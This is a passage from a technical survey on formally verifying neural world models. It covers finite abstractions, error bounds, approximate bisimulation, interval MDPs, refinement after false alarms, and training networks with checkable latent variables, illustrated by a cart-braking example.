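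*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves a general rule of this kind in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The rule's error figures come from runs on sample prompts, so the result for a real language model is still a measurement.

The same arithmetic applies to rollouts. Suppose an engineer replaces the update function with a simpler formula that is off by at most e at each step, and one step can magnify a difference by a factor of at most K. After T steps, the error is at most

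e (1 + K + K² + … + Kᵀ⁻¹).

For 50 steps, this is 50e if K is 1 and about 1,164e if K is 1.1. If K is 0.9, the error stays below 10e no matter how long the rollout is.

The transition queries avoid this accumulation because each one starts afresh from all latent states in R̂ with a given label. But this also discards all information about the cart from earlier steps except its label, which can lead to false alarms. Where a query stays unresolved, an engineer could also try to bound how often the transition occurs, which requires a model with probabilities.

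### Reading a finite machine out of a network

Some networks are already close to finite transition systems. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents a method that turns small recurrent networks into programs. The method trains a network on a task with discrete data, such as text symbols or integers, and looks for a finite set of hidden states. It then records in lookup tables which hidden state follows which for each input. If the hidden states represent integers or bits, the method searches for formulas that reproduce the tables and writes those formulas as code.

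A model checker could work directly with such a table. The result is sound only if each entry holds for every hidden state the network can reach, including any that differ slightly from the recorded ones. Checking this again requires a query about a region. The approach is also less promising for a network that predicts motion, because positions and speeds vary continuously and the latent states may not form separate clusters.

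### Proofs in two parts

Verifiers are complicated programs, and Elboher and colleagues point out that errors in them can undermine their results. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. These proofs can be very large because they must record every split.

Elboher and colleagues propose simplifying the network first to make the proofs smaller. One part of the complete proof then shows that the property holds for the simplified network, and the other shows that the simplified network over-approximates the original.

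A network can be simplified by merging neurons whose values lie in similar ranges and replacing their effect with an interval. For example, suppose two neurons always have values between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next unit multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The simplified network drops both neurons and adds an unknown number from that interval. The original network's result is then among those the simplified network allows.

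Their simplified network is still a neural network, not a finite model, but the proof for the cart could be divided the same way. The first part would be the model checker's result, and the second would be a proof for every omitted transition, together with the proof about R̂. The framework was still in progress when they published it, and they had not yet measured how much smaller the proofs become.

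*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) notes that its proofs describe the network in exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds after each operation. To cover the network as it runs, the queries would have to allow for the largest possible rounding error.

### Which costs can AI-written proofs remove?

AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Earlier, people needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

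For neural networks, this could remove much of the human labour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies the main obstacle to larger compact proofs as having to write a separate proof by hand for each model and task. Ladner and Althoff have already used AI tools to formalize their mathematical results in Lean. AI systems could also propose abstraction maps, regions for R̂ or better ways to split a query. Even many bad suggestions would do no harm, because the checker rejects any proof that fails.

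The computation is harder to avoid. A proof that splits a region into a billion cases must check them all, whoever writes it, unless someone finds an argument that covers many at once. Such arguments often exist for software, because programmers usually have a reason to expect their code to work, but training gives no such assurance about a network's weights. If Gross and colleagues are right that the cancellation of small errors often has no short explanation, then in those cases no author can write a short proof that depends on it. And if the network can step into the crash from somewhere in R̂, that query has no refutation.

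### How large are the networks?

The answer depends on what the proof covers, and the examples here are not necessarily records.

Hadad and colleagues analysed complete networks. The largest, for traffic signs, has about 273,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes they give. Somani worked with a model the size of GPT-2 Small and proved that a circuit with three connections picks the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to a rebuilt model, in which Somani removed layer normalization, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted how those programs affect the output. For the closely related task of closing brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

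The largest model Zhang and colleagues tested was GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. In its second layer, they certified the main target of attention in 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Their attacks failed to change the target in 91% of cases, so the true share of cases in which it withstands attack lies between 41% and 91%. Beyond the first layer, the certificates fall short of proof because they use an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, although 450 checks of the method on two smaller models found no false certificates.

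| Work | Network | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | up to about 273,000 parameters | whole network, small regions around three images |
| Somani | rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 Small | one circuit, 1,280 prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium, 355 million parameters | attention in an early layer, with a sampled error term |
| Ladner and Althoff | models including Llama 3.2 with about a billion | stand-ins for single layers, regions drawn from samples |

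Liu and Chen's world model has less than twice as many parameters as the traffic-sign network, so the size of the regions may be more of an obstacle than the number of parameters. In the traffic-sign experiments, each pixel could change by only 0.001. When Hadad and colleagues raised the permitted change for the digit network from 0.01 to 0.05, the verified circuits grew from about 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons, and the search took 28 minutes instead of 10. None of the circuits that had been accepted on the basis of samples held across the larger region.

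A label such as (near, fast) covers a range of distances and speeds, combined with every possible value of the rest of the latent state. An engineer can divide this region into smaller pieces and verify each one, but dividing it along all 192 coordinates would produce far too many. The engineer has to divide it only along the few directions that strongly affect the next label, which interventions can help find. Dividing four directions into ten intervals each gives 10,000 pieces. Verification must still cover all possible values in the other 188 dimensions, so this works only if those dimensions have little influence on the next label.

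## Can the remaining mismatch be built into the checked model?

Even after an engineer divides the near zone into thousands of pieces, the abstract model may fail to predict some steps because the rest of the latent state still has some influence. The engineer can build this error into the checked model by adding extra transitions, using ranges of probabilities, or adding a safety margin to the property. Each method requires the engineer to know something different about the error.

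### Extra transitions

An abstract model that keeps every transition a verifier failed to refute already includes its error as extra behaviour. Abate and colleagues add behaviour more selectively, by approximating a system with a simpler formula and allowing every result within a proved distance of the formula's prediction.

For the cart, let p(z) be the distance and speed that α reads from latent state z before sorting them into far or near and slow or fast. Let N be a formula that predicts the next distance and speed from the present ones. The bound e on its error must satisfy

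‖p(f(z, a)) − N(p(z), a)‖ ≤ e for every z in R̂ and every permitted action a,

where R̂ is again a set that certainly contains every reachable latent state. The abstract model permits every distance and speed within e of the prediction. Whatever step the network takes, its difference from the prediction is at most e, so the abstract model contains that step too.

Suppose "fast" begins at 2 m/s and the formula predicts speeds to within 0.1 m/s. If it predicts 2.05 m/s, the network's value lies between 1.95 and 2.15 m/s, so the model needs both a slow and a fast successor. If it predicts 1.5 m/s, the model needs only a slow successor. Extra transitions are therefore needed only when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels.

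Abate and colleagues, whose systems change continuously instead of in steps, find the formula and the bound by alternating between two programs. The first trains a small network on sampled states. The second searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, the first program retrains with that state and some nearby points added to its data. If it proves no such state exists, the bound holds throughout the region.

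The bound e must cover the largest error in the region, however rare that error is. If the formula is wrong by 1 m/s in a single latent state, e must be at least 1 m/s for the whole region, unless the engineer divides the region and proves a separate bound for each part.

The same approach can represent randomness if the randomness is bounded. Akinwande and colleagues generate the variation in their camera images from a few physically meaningful quantities, each with a bounded range. A verifier can then cover every combination of values within those ranges, including unlikely ones.

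### Ranges of probabilities

Transitions that record only which states can follow which are useless for a world model with Gaussian draws, because those draws are unbounded. Transitions with probabilities can distinguish a crash that happens half the time from one that happens once in a billion steps.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition system that assigns a probability to each next state, given the current state and action. An interval MDP assigns a range of probabilities instead. For example, braking from (near, fast) might lead to (near, slow) with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) estimates the probabilities from data, so it uses confidence intervals as the ranges. The model checker computes the worst result that any probabilities within the ranges can produce.

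This result is a valid upper bound on the network's own probability of a crash if the ranges are right for every latent state behind a label, not just on average. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) shows how to learn ranges from noisy observations that meet this requirement throughout each abstract region, with a stated confidence. Its factored method needed up to 23 times less memory than an existing method and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The test systems included a pendulum and a four-dimensional robot, which are much smaller than a latent state of 192 numbers.

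*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to obtain the ranges. The first estimates them from samples. With enough samples, every range is either exactly zero or clearly above zero. The second uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the next state can change when the present one changes slightly. This method is cautious and may add transitions that no sample shows, with ranges that start at zero. In a safety check this is harmless, because the added transitions can only overstate the risk of a crash. The sampling method can remove a transition into the crash, and only statistical confidence supports that removal.

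Researchers have already used such models to check neural controllers. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* mentions MOSAIC, which represents a controller and its environment together as an MDP or interval MDP and passes that model to the model checker PRISM.

### A safety margin

The engineer can also leave the abstract model unchanged and check a stricter property, which Abate presents as the alternative to putting the error into an interval MDP. This approach relies on approximate bisimulation, a relaxed form of bisimulation. *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that a world model can be reduced without changing its predictions exactly when the merged states are bisimilar. Approximate bisimulation allows the observable outputs of related states in the two systems to differ by at most a fixed margin, and each step of one system must have a matching step in the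 other that leads to related states again.

Measurements along two matching runs then never differ by more than the margin. Suppose the abstract cart's distance from the wall always stays within 0.2 m of the network's prediction, and its speed within 0.3 m/s. To show that the network never predicts contact at more than 2 m/s, the engineer checks that the abstract cart never comes within 0.2 m of the wall at more than 1.7 m/s.

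It is hard to find a margin that holds after every step. If each step shrinks existing differences to 0.9 times their size and adds an error of at most e, the margin can be 10e, the limit calculated earlier for rollouts. If steps can magnify differences, there may be no fixed margin.

Coarse labels create a similar problem when a label contains both safe and unsafe latent states. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) replaces a property that has this problem with a "conservative hull", which the abstract model can decide from its cells alone. Anything that satisfies the hull also satisfies the original property, and the paper proves that every property has a unique minimum hull. For the cart, this would mean treating a label as unsafe if it contains any unsafe latent state.

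A margin in latent space doesn't automatically give a margin in the real world. According to *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026), safety filters computed in a world model's latent space have worked in practice, but their developers left open how to prove that the result transfers to the real system. The paper also cites a finding that even an exact latent model can hide directions that matter for safety.

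### A 2% error in the cart

For random systems, the margin can apply to the probability of a crash. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, call two states ε-bisimilar if they have the same label and can match each other's moves with a loss of probability of at most ε. Whatever set of states one may enter next, the other must enter related states with a probability at most ε lower. They prove that the probability of any property of the next k steps then differs between the two states by at most

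1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

No smaller bound holds in general. In one example, one of two states never reaches a target, while the other reaches it with probability ε at each step.

The paper tests the method on an invented weather model in which rain depends on humidity. With humidity divided into 1,000 intervals, the finite model gave a 36.54% chance of two rainy days in a row within three days, with an error margin of 0.3 percentage points. The exact probability is 36.58%.

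Suppose the model checker has proved that the six-state cart model never reaches (contact, fast). Suppose also that the network draws its latent states at random and, from every latent state, has at most a 2% chance of taking a step the model doesn't permit. Such a step could lead anywhere, so in the worst case the cart crashes immediately. The chance that 10 steps in a row follow the model is at least 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the chance of reaching the unsafe state within those steps is at most 18.3%. Over 100 steps, the bound rises to 86.7%, which is too weak to be useful in practice.

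Knowing where the error arises can tighten the bound. If it arises only in "near", and the model allows at most three steps there, the bound is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. This holds for rollouts of any length, because a rollout follows the model until its first unpredicted step, and the model allows at most three steps where that could happen. The six states can't express this limit, so the engineer would have to add a counter for the steps spent near the wall. With the counter, the bound falls by two thirds, although the network predicts no better than before.

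This works only if the definition of ε-bisimilar is strict. Bian and Abate show that a weaker definition from earlier papers, which compares only complete groups of related states, can relate a state that is certain to reach a target within two steps to one that never reaches it. In their example, the two are connected by a chain of intermediate states, each almost identical to the next. The label (near, fast) may contain such a chain of latent states, from a cart that has just entered the zone to one that is about to hit the wall. An engineer therefore has to compare all pairs of latent states with the same label, not just neighbouring ones.

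### When 2% is not a probability

In a deterministic network, a latent state has exactly one successor for each action, so its chance of an unpredicted step is 0 or 1, not a value such as 2%. The same limit applies to Bian and Abate's condition for building a finite model, which requires that any two states with the same label have probabilities of reaching each group of labels that differ by at most ε. If two latent states share a label, such as (near, fast), but have different next labels under the same action, these probabilities differ by 1, so ε has to be 1 and the bound is useless. If no such pair exists, ε is 0 and the coarse variables have closure.

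A measured error of 2% in such a network means that the abstract model gets the next step wrong from 2% of latent states. Suppose 2% of the starting states have hot brakes and the cart crashes from all of them. It would be false to tell the owner of a cart with hot brakes that the risk is at most 18.3%, because the crash is certain.

The measurement can also be wrong for a random start. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, describe a state space divided into cells. Every trajectory from the starting cell enters one part of another cell, and every state in that part moves to an unsafe cell in the next step. If a researcher samples states from across the second cell, some move to safety, so the estimated risk is below 100% even though the true risk from the starting cell is 100%. For the cart, only 2% of the near zone might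 be dangerous, but every rollout might enter the zone in that 2%.

To avoid this mistake, the engineer can measure the error at each step on the latent states that rollouts visit at that step. If the risk of an error is at most 2% at each step, adding the risks over 10 steps gives a bound of 20% for a random start, even if the errors are dependent. A bound of 18.3% isn't justified, because it requires the risk at each step to stay at or below 2% whatever happened in earlier steps.

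| What the 2% describes | What the claim covers | Upper bound on the risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance from every latent state | 10 steps | 18.3% |
| Chance from every latent state | 100 steps | 86.7% |
| Chance from every latent state in "near", with at most three steps there | any number of steps | 5.9% |
| Average over the latent states visited at each step | 10 steps from a random start | 20% |
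| The same average, in a deterministic network | any one chosen start | 100% |

To check a claim about every starting state of a deterministic network, the engineer has to add the unpredicted step as an ordinary transition, without a probability. If that transition leads to a crash, the model checker will report the crash.

### Guarantees from sampled rollouts

If a claim about randomly chosen starting states is enough, Coppola and colleagues' method can build the abstract model directly from rollouts. Its abstract states are short sequences of labels. With sequences of three, one state might be "far, far, near". The next state must begin with its last two labels, "far, near", so the sequences determine the transitions. The model can be wrong only if it misses a sequence that the system can produce.

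The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a new rollout contains a sequence absent from the sampled rollouts. The bound depends on the number of sampled rollouts and the size of the smallest subset of them that contains every sequence seen so far. If that subset is small, unseen sequences are probably rare.

In one experiment, Coppola and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs of a simulated agent that had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. Each run lasted 40 steps. The runs contained 27 different sequences, each 27 labels long, and three runs together contained all of them. Using a model checker, the researchers verified that the model built from these sequences always reached the target safely. With a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹², the agent therefore reaches the target safely within 40 steps from at least 99.59% of random starts.

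As with other statistical tests, the abstraction isn't needed to check a single property. At the same confidence, 10,000 independent runs without a failure show directly that the failure rate is below 0.28%, a tighter bound than 0.41%. But the abstract model's guarantee also covers properties of the label sequences that nobody thought of when recording the runs.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to longer rollouts. In an example from Coppola and colleagues, every long trajectory eventually makes a certain change of label, but only a tiny share of two-step samples contain it. To cover unlimited time, they need to know how long the system can take to show its rare behaviour, which they derive for stable linear systems. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024) extends the approach to systems with a choice of actions and to several classes of nonlinear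 systems. Applying these results to a large recurrent network would require a proof that the network belongs to one of those classes.

Approximate bisimulation also has sample-based guarantees. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) bounds the difference between an unknown environment and a discrete latent model learned from it, with a stated confidence. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) explains that when the bisimulation distance is small, the two models have close probabilities of reaching a given set of states, which model checking requires.

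In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) criticizes current estimates of abstraction error for being conservative and for often assuming that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trains in the main corridor of a warehouse and later discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data didn't include the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes updating the certificates during operation and marking such routes as uncertified.

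### Refining the model after a false alarm

Every way of representing the error makes the abstract model more cautious, so the engineer should expect false alarms. The counterexample-guided refinement of Clarke and colleagues removes them where they occur, which is often cheaper than making the whole model more precise. For a world model, one round would look like this:

1. The model checker reports a path to the crash.
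2. The engineer looks for a rollout with the same labels, either by running the network from many starting states or by asking a verifier whether one exists.
3. If there is such a rollout, the network really predicts a crash, and refining the model won't help.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the engineer finds the first step of the path that no rollout can follow.
5. The engineer changes the coarse variables to separate the latent states that rollouts reach just before that step (the harmless group) from others with the same label that do take it (the dangerous group), and runs the model checker again.

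If the engineer finds no such rollout and the verifier runs out of time, the alarm stays unresolved.

Interchange tests could help with step 5. The engineer takes a latent state from the harmless group, replaces its activations along a few directions with those from the dangerous group, and checks whether the network now predicts a crash. Distributed alignment search could learn which directions have this effect. If they encode distance, the near zone needs a finer division. If they encode something the checked model doesn't track, such as brake temperature, that is a candidate for a new variable. The swap may create a latent state that no rollout reaches, so the candidate is worth keeping only if adding it allows the verifier to refute the transition.

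Refinement has worked on causal models of controllers, though for a different purpose. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* searches recorded runs, some of which ended in failure, for the decision that caused a failure. The method must find one run in which both the decision and the failure occur and another in which neither does, and it looks for these two runs in a small subset of the recordings. It must also show that the failure follows the decision in all comparable runs. It checks this on an over-approximation that merges similar states, removing spurious counterexamples until the check succeeds. The method must not merge states that lead to different places along the suspected causal path, a requirement that resembles closure.

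The method may never finish, but any cause it reports is correct for the recorded runs. In a simulated moon landing, it handled 80,000 runs in less than 250 seconds. Without abstraction, the faster of two solvers exceeded its limit of 1,200 seconds at 55,000 runs. Starting with a very small subset made the method slower. On 1,000 runs of a simulated car, a subset of 1% needed 28 refinements and about a second, while a subset of 10% needed two refinements and about a tenth of a second.

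An engineer could use such a method after step 3 to find out which decision led to a real crash. But it doesn't prove safety, and its variables are positions, speeds and actions rather than directions inside a network. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) refines a probabilistic abstraction of a system with a neural controller, but it doesn't use the controller's internal variables either. A brief literature search found no refinement loop that takes its new variables from interpretability, though the search was too limited to rule one out.

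Delgrange suggests a loop in which a language model writes a small world model as a program for a model checker, receives counterexamples and revises the program. Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no results for this loop. The loop's verifier checks the program against a specification, so a proof about an existing neural world model would also need the program to over-approximate that network.

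### Different variables for different situations

Each new variable multiplies the number of abstract states. Adding brake temperature, hot or cool, to the cart model doubles its six states to 12. If the temperature matters only near the wall, the engineer can split just the two near states, for a total of eight. This adds some nondeterminism, because the model has to allow both temperatures whenever the cart enters the area near the wall.

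Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to causal abstraction. They divide the inputs into groups, give each group its own high-level model, and switch off the other models' variables for that group. They assign inputs that fit none of the proposed models to a trivial model, which computes the answer in a single step and so doesn't describe the network's internal workings.

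To form the groups, they test every pair of inputs under every high-level model. For each model, they start with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and keep adding inputs until the average IIA would fall below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest resulting group to its model, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs.

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to solve two tasks perfectly. One task was to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Early layers kept the three numbers separate and the last layers held only the sum, but in the layers between, no single model of the partial sums fitted all inputs. Combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 90% and above.

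The second task was to evaluate short logical formulas, of which there are only 64. At an IIA threshold of 100%, single models covered at most about half the formulas, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, combining models brought no gain because each model alone already covered all the formulas. Combining therefore helps most at strict thresholds, which are the ones that matter for verification.

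But these groups are lists of inputs, and a world model has far too many latent states to list. A model checker would need a rule for determining which variables apply in a given latent state, and the engineer would have to prove that the rule and the transitions hold throughout each group. The 12% of formulas left to the trivial model have no internal variable to track. For the corresponding latent states of a world model, the checked model would have to include every transition that a verifier can't refute. If rollouts can reach the crash through those states, the property remains unproved.

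## Can a world model be trained to have checkable states?

Researchers usually look for coarse variables only after a network has been trained, so they must accept whatever closure those variables have. During training, engineers can add loss terms that penalize the network when chosen activations fail to encode chosen variables.

### Training with swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the interchange test into a training method called interchange intervention training. The researcher decides in advance which activations A will stand for which variable Y of a high-level model H. Training then minimizes

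Σ ℓ( L(b, A ← A(s)), H(b, Y ← Y(s)) ),

where L is the network, ℓ measures the difference between the two outputs, and the sum runs over pairs of base input b and source input s. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for suitable directions. Here the directions are fixed and the weights change.

Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Each of its two hidden units is meant to carry one input but also contains a trace of the other. The first unit is 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, the second is 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network answers True if their sum exceeds 1. This gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. But if the network runs on the base (0, 1) while its first unit takes the value it has on the source (1, 0), the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers False where the high-level model answers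 True. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way. After one training step on a failed swap, all 32 passed.

If the loss is zero on every pair of inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) repeats this guarantee in an application to type 1 diabetes and adds that the result can depend on which parts of the network the researcher assigns to which variables.

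### A loss for the cart

The same idea can be adapted to a world model. Suppose 16 of the cart network's 192 latent numbers, the designated part d, should carry distance and speed, while the other 176, r, may hold anything else. A small classifier q reads d and gives a probability to each of the six coarse states, and α(z) is the most probable one. The engineer knows the true coarse state c of each training example from a simulator, and writes down the set G(c, a) of next states that the abstract model will permit. A suitable loss is the average over the training data of

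prediction error − λ log q(c | d) − μ log Σ q(s′ | d′), summing over s′ in G(c, a).

The coefficients λ and μ weight the last two terms. To compute d′, the engineer combines the d of one latent state with the r of another, applies the update function f, and takes the designated part of the result.

The second term makes d carry the correct labels. The third penalizes any probability assigned to next states outside the permitted set, whatever the value of r. It sums over a set because, without closure, a coarse state can have several successors.

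Suppose G never contains more than two states. If the loss's third term, without its weight, is below 0.4 for some latent state, the permitted states have a combined probability above two thirds, so the most probable next label must be one of them. If the term were below 0.4 for every reachable latent state and permitted action, with no swap, the abstract model's transitions would be sound.

Training only gives the average over the examples used. The average can be 0.001 even if one step in 400 exceeds the 0.4 limit, and it gives no bound for latent states that never came up in training.

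Geiger and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows that a good training score can be misleading. The network's input is four digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training data never had certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. When the swaps only exchanged digits in the same position, IIA was 99.47% on the training data and 16.88% on the test data. When the swaps also moved digits between positions, which created the combinations that the data lacked, IIA was 99.00% on the training data and 94.85% on the test data. An engineer can do the same for a cart with hot brakes, but only if they think of that case in advance.

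The transition queries are therefore still necessary, but the third term could make them easier because it trains the network to reduce how much r influences the next label.

### Information outside the designated part

A network can pass all the swaps it was trained on while undesignated parts still affect its answers. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports this in small transformers trained to follow known programs. They reached 100% IIA on validation data, but swapping activations outside the designated parts often changed the answer too.

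They therefore added a "strictness loss", which penalizes the network if swapping an undesignated part makes its answer to the base input incorrect. With this loss, the networks reached 100% on both kinds of swap. The third term of the cart's loss has a similar effect, because everything a world model carries from one step to the next passes through the latent state, and the swap replaces all of r.

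Gupta and colleagues point out that their loss makes the undesignated parts irrelevant for inputs like those in training, but not necessarily for others. When they set activations in these parts to zero instead of swapping them, some of the parts did affect the output. This may mean that the intended programs don't describe the networks completely, although many researchers consider zeroing activations an unreliable test.

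These networks each perform a single task, and most took one to eight hours to train on one graphics processor. Mueller and colleagues used the method to train a six-layer transformer with activation vectors of only 64 numbers, and the final training run took 70 hours on an H100, a much faster processor. This suggests that the method could take a lot of compute for a large world model, although the 70-hour figure isn't a comparison with ordinary training.

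### Learning a small closed model

Another option is to learn a second model that is closed by design. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trained an encoder φ that maps an observed state x to a latent state, together with a latent model that predicts the reward and the next latent state. The latent model's only inputs are φ(x) and the action, so nothing else can affect its predictions.

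The training uses two losses. The reward loss is the difference between the real and the predicted reward. The transition loss is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the encoded next state and the predicted distribution. This distance is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, that turns one distribution into the other. If the dynamics are deterministic, it is the distance between φ(x′), the encoding of the real next state x′, and the predicted latent state. The commuting condition requires these two to be equal, and the loss measures how far apart they are.

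The losses limit how much the latent model can misjudge the value of an action, meaning the expected sum of discounted rewards that follow it. Let L_R and L_P be the largest reward and transition losses over all states and actions. For every state and action, the error in value is then at most

(L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and K limits how quickly values can change between nearby latent states. If L_R and L_P are averages over the states that a policy visits, the same formula bounds only the average error over those states.

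Only the first version covers every state, but Gelada and colleagues note that the largest losses often can't be measured in large tasks because many parts of the state space have no data. In their experiments, they minimize average losses and assume deterministic dynamics. From these averages they derive a bound for individual pairs of states, but it grows in inverse proportion to how often the policy visits those states, as does the bound Rosas proved.

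In one experiment, an agent drove around a ring-shaped track, and the encoder received images of 32 by 32 pixels. The two-number latent state recovered the agent's position. With four identical tracks, the encoder's output barely depended on which one the agent was on, as bisimulation requires. Training can get stuck for a time on a latent state that is always zero, because such a state is perfectly predictable. The transition loss is then zero, and only the reward loss pushes training away from it.

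DeepMDP's latent states are vectors of real numbers, so a model checker can't list them. Delgrange and colleagues replaced them with strings of bits. They reserved some bits for labels such as "unsafe" and copied these labels directly from the environment, so no latent state represents both safe and unsafe environment states. This meets one of the two conditions for soundness by construction.

With discrete states, the transition loss L_P is the average difference between two sets of probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. The average error in the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most γL_P/(1 − γ). The theorem requires about 22,000 steps to estimate the losses to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The estimate of L_P is cautious because it averages 1 minus the probability that the latent model gave to what actually happened at each step, so even a perfect model of a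 fair coin toss would get an estimated loss of 0.5.

The original training method used variational autoencoders, which minimize a substitute for these losses and can map nearly all states to one or two latent states. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* minimizes the losses more directly and was up to ten times faster. The method takes a trained controller and learns a discrete model and a simplified controller that acts on the model's states. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez then computed the probability of failure in the discrete model for five standard control tasks. The last column of the table applies the bound above to their transition losses, using their discount factor of 0.99.

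| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted probability of failure | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so all five bounds are uninformative. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05, the transition loss would have to be about 0.0005, which is 260 to 1,300 times smaller than the losses in the table. The computed probabilities may still be accurate, but these bounds don't guarantee it. Discounting also lowers the computed probability of late failures. A crash certain at step 200 gets a probability of only 0.13.

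These methods abstract an environment under a given controller. An engineer could replace the environment with an existing neural world model and learn a discrete model of that network. Alternatively, the engineer could discard the network and plan with the discrete model itself. A model checker could then examine every state of the model in use, and there would be no gap between network and abstraction. The transition loss would instead measure the gap between the discrete model and the world.

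### Proposals from 2026

Several 2026 papers argue for building such structure into world models from the start. Most present research programmes or theory and do not measure whether the resulting states are easier to check.

Delgrange wants agents to learn a world model and its abstraction together, with a verifier that issues certificates for both the specification and the quality of the abstraction. The proposal includes safe policy improvement, which accepts a new controller only if it is at least as good as the old one under every model consistent with the data. Delgrange acknowledges that existing such methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces.

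In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) propose "mechanistic world models" built from reusable mechanisms, each made up of some variables and a function that changes them. They argue that researchers can't reliably extract such structure after training, partly because Vafa and colleagues found networks that predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. They also object that interpretability explains the model and not the world. This matters less for a proof about the network, which is a statement about the model. But a network without simple mechanisms is less likely to have a small closed set of variables.

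*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) defines a world model whose state lists objects, their properties and their interactions, and surveys which of these parts data can determine. Under suitable assumptions, data determine the latent state only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. This wouldn't identify which latent direction represents distance or where "near" begins. The cart's loss avoids this problem because the simulator supplies the labels.

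*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) does report measurements. Its network predicts how fast a latent state of 32 numbers is changing and adds that change at each step. During training, the network runs on its own predictions for 10 to 40 steps, and the loss compares each predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual observation. The table shows the share of variation in the encoded observations that these rollouts explained after one second, averaged over three tasks. It also shows the rewards, which can reach 1,000.

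| Model | Parameters | Variation explained | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 16% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 18 million | 0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| Small baseline, trained on single steps | 300,000 | 51% | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| world2vec | 300,000 | 98% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The network's small size may matter more for verification than this average accuracy. The update function has about 42,000 parameters and three hidden layers of 128 units, making it much smaller than the traffic-sign network that Hadad and colleagues verified over small regions. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a version whose update function is a polynomial with few terms, though its states are still continuous.

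### What does the structure cost?

In most measurements so far, forcing a network to use a few chosen variables has improved its results, although the constraint could make it predict less well. In the digit task, training with swaps raised accuracy on the test data from 0% to 94%, while accuracy on the training data stayed above 99%. Adding DeepMDP's losses to an existing game-playing program improved its results on nearly all of 60 Atari games. The simplified controllers in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* matched the original ones on the five control tasks, although controllers for simulated robots that are very sensitive to noise took a lot of work to simplify.

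These results have limits. The digit task used a correct high-level model, and even with a correct model, the position of the designated activations matters. In a language task, Geiger and colleagues got nearly perfect results from layer 6 onwards but lower accuracy with the first few layers. On CartPole, world2vec scored far below DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, but those two models learned from rewards while practising the task, whereas world2vec learned from random actions without rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the structure reduces performance.

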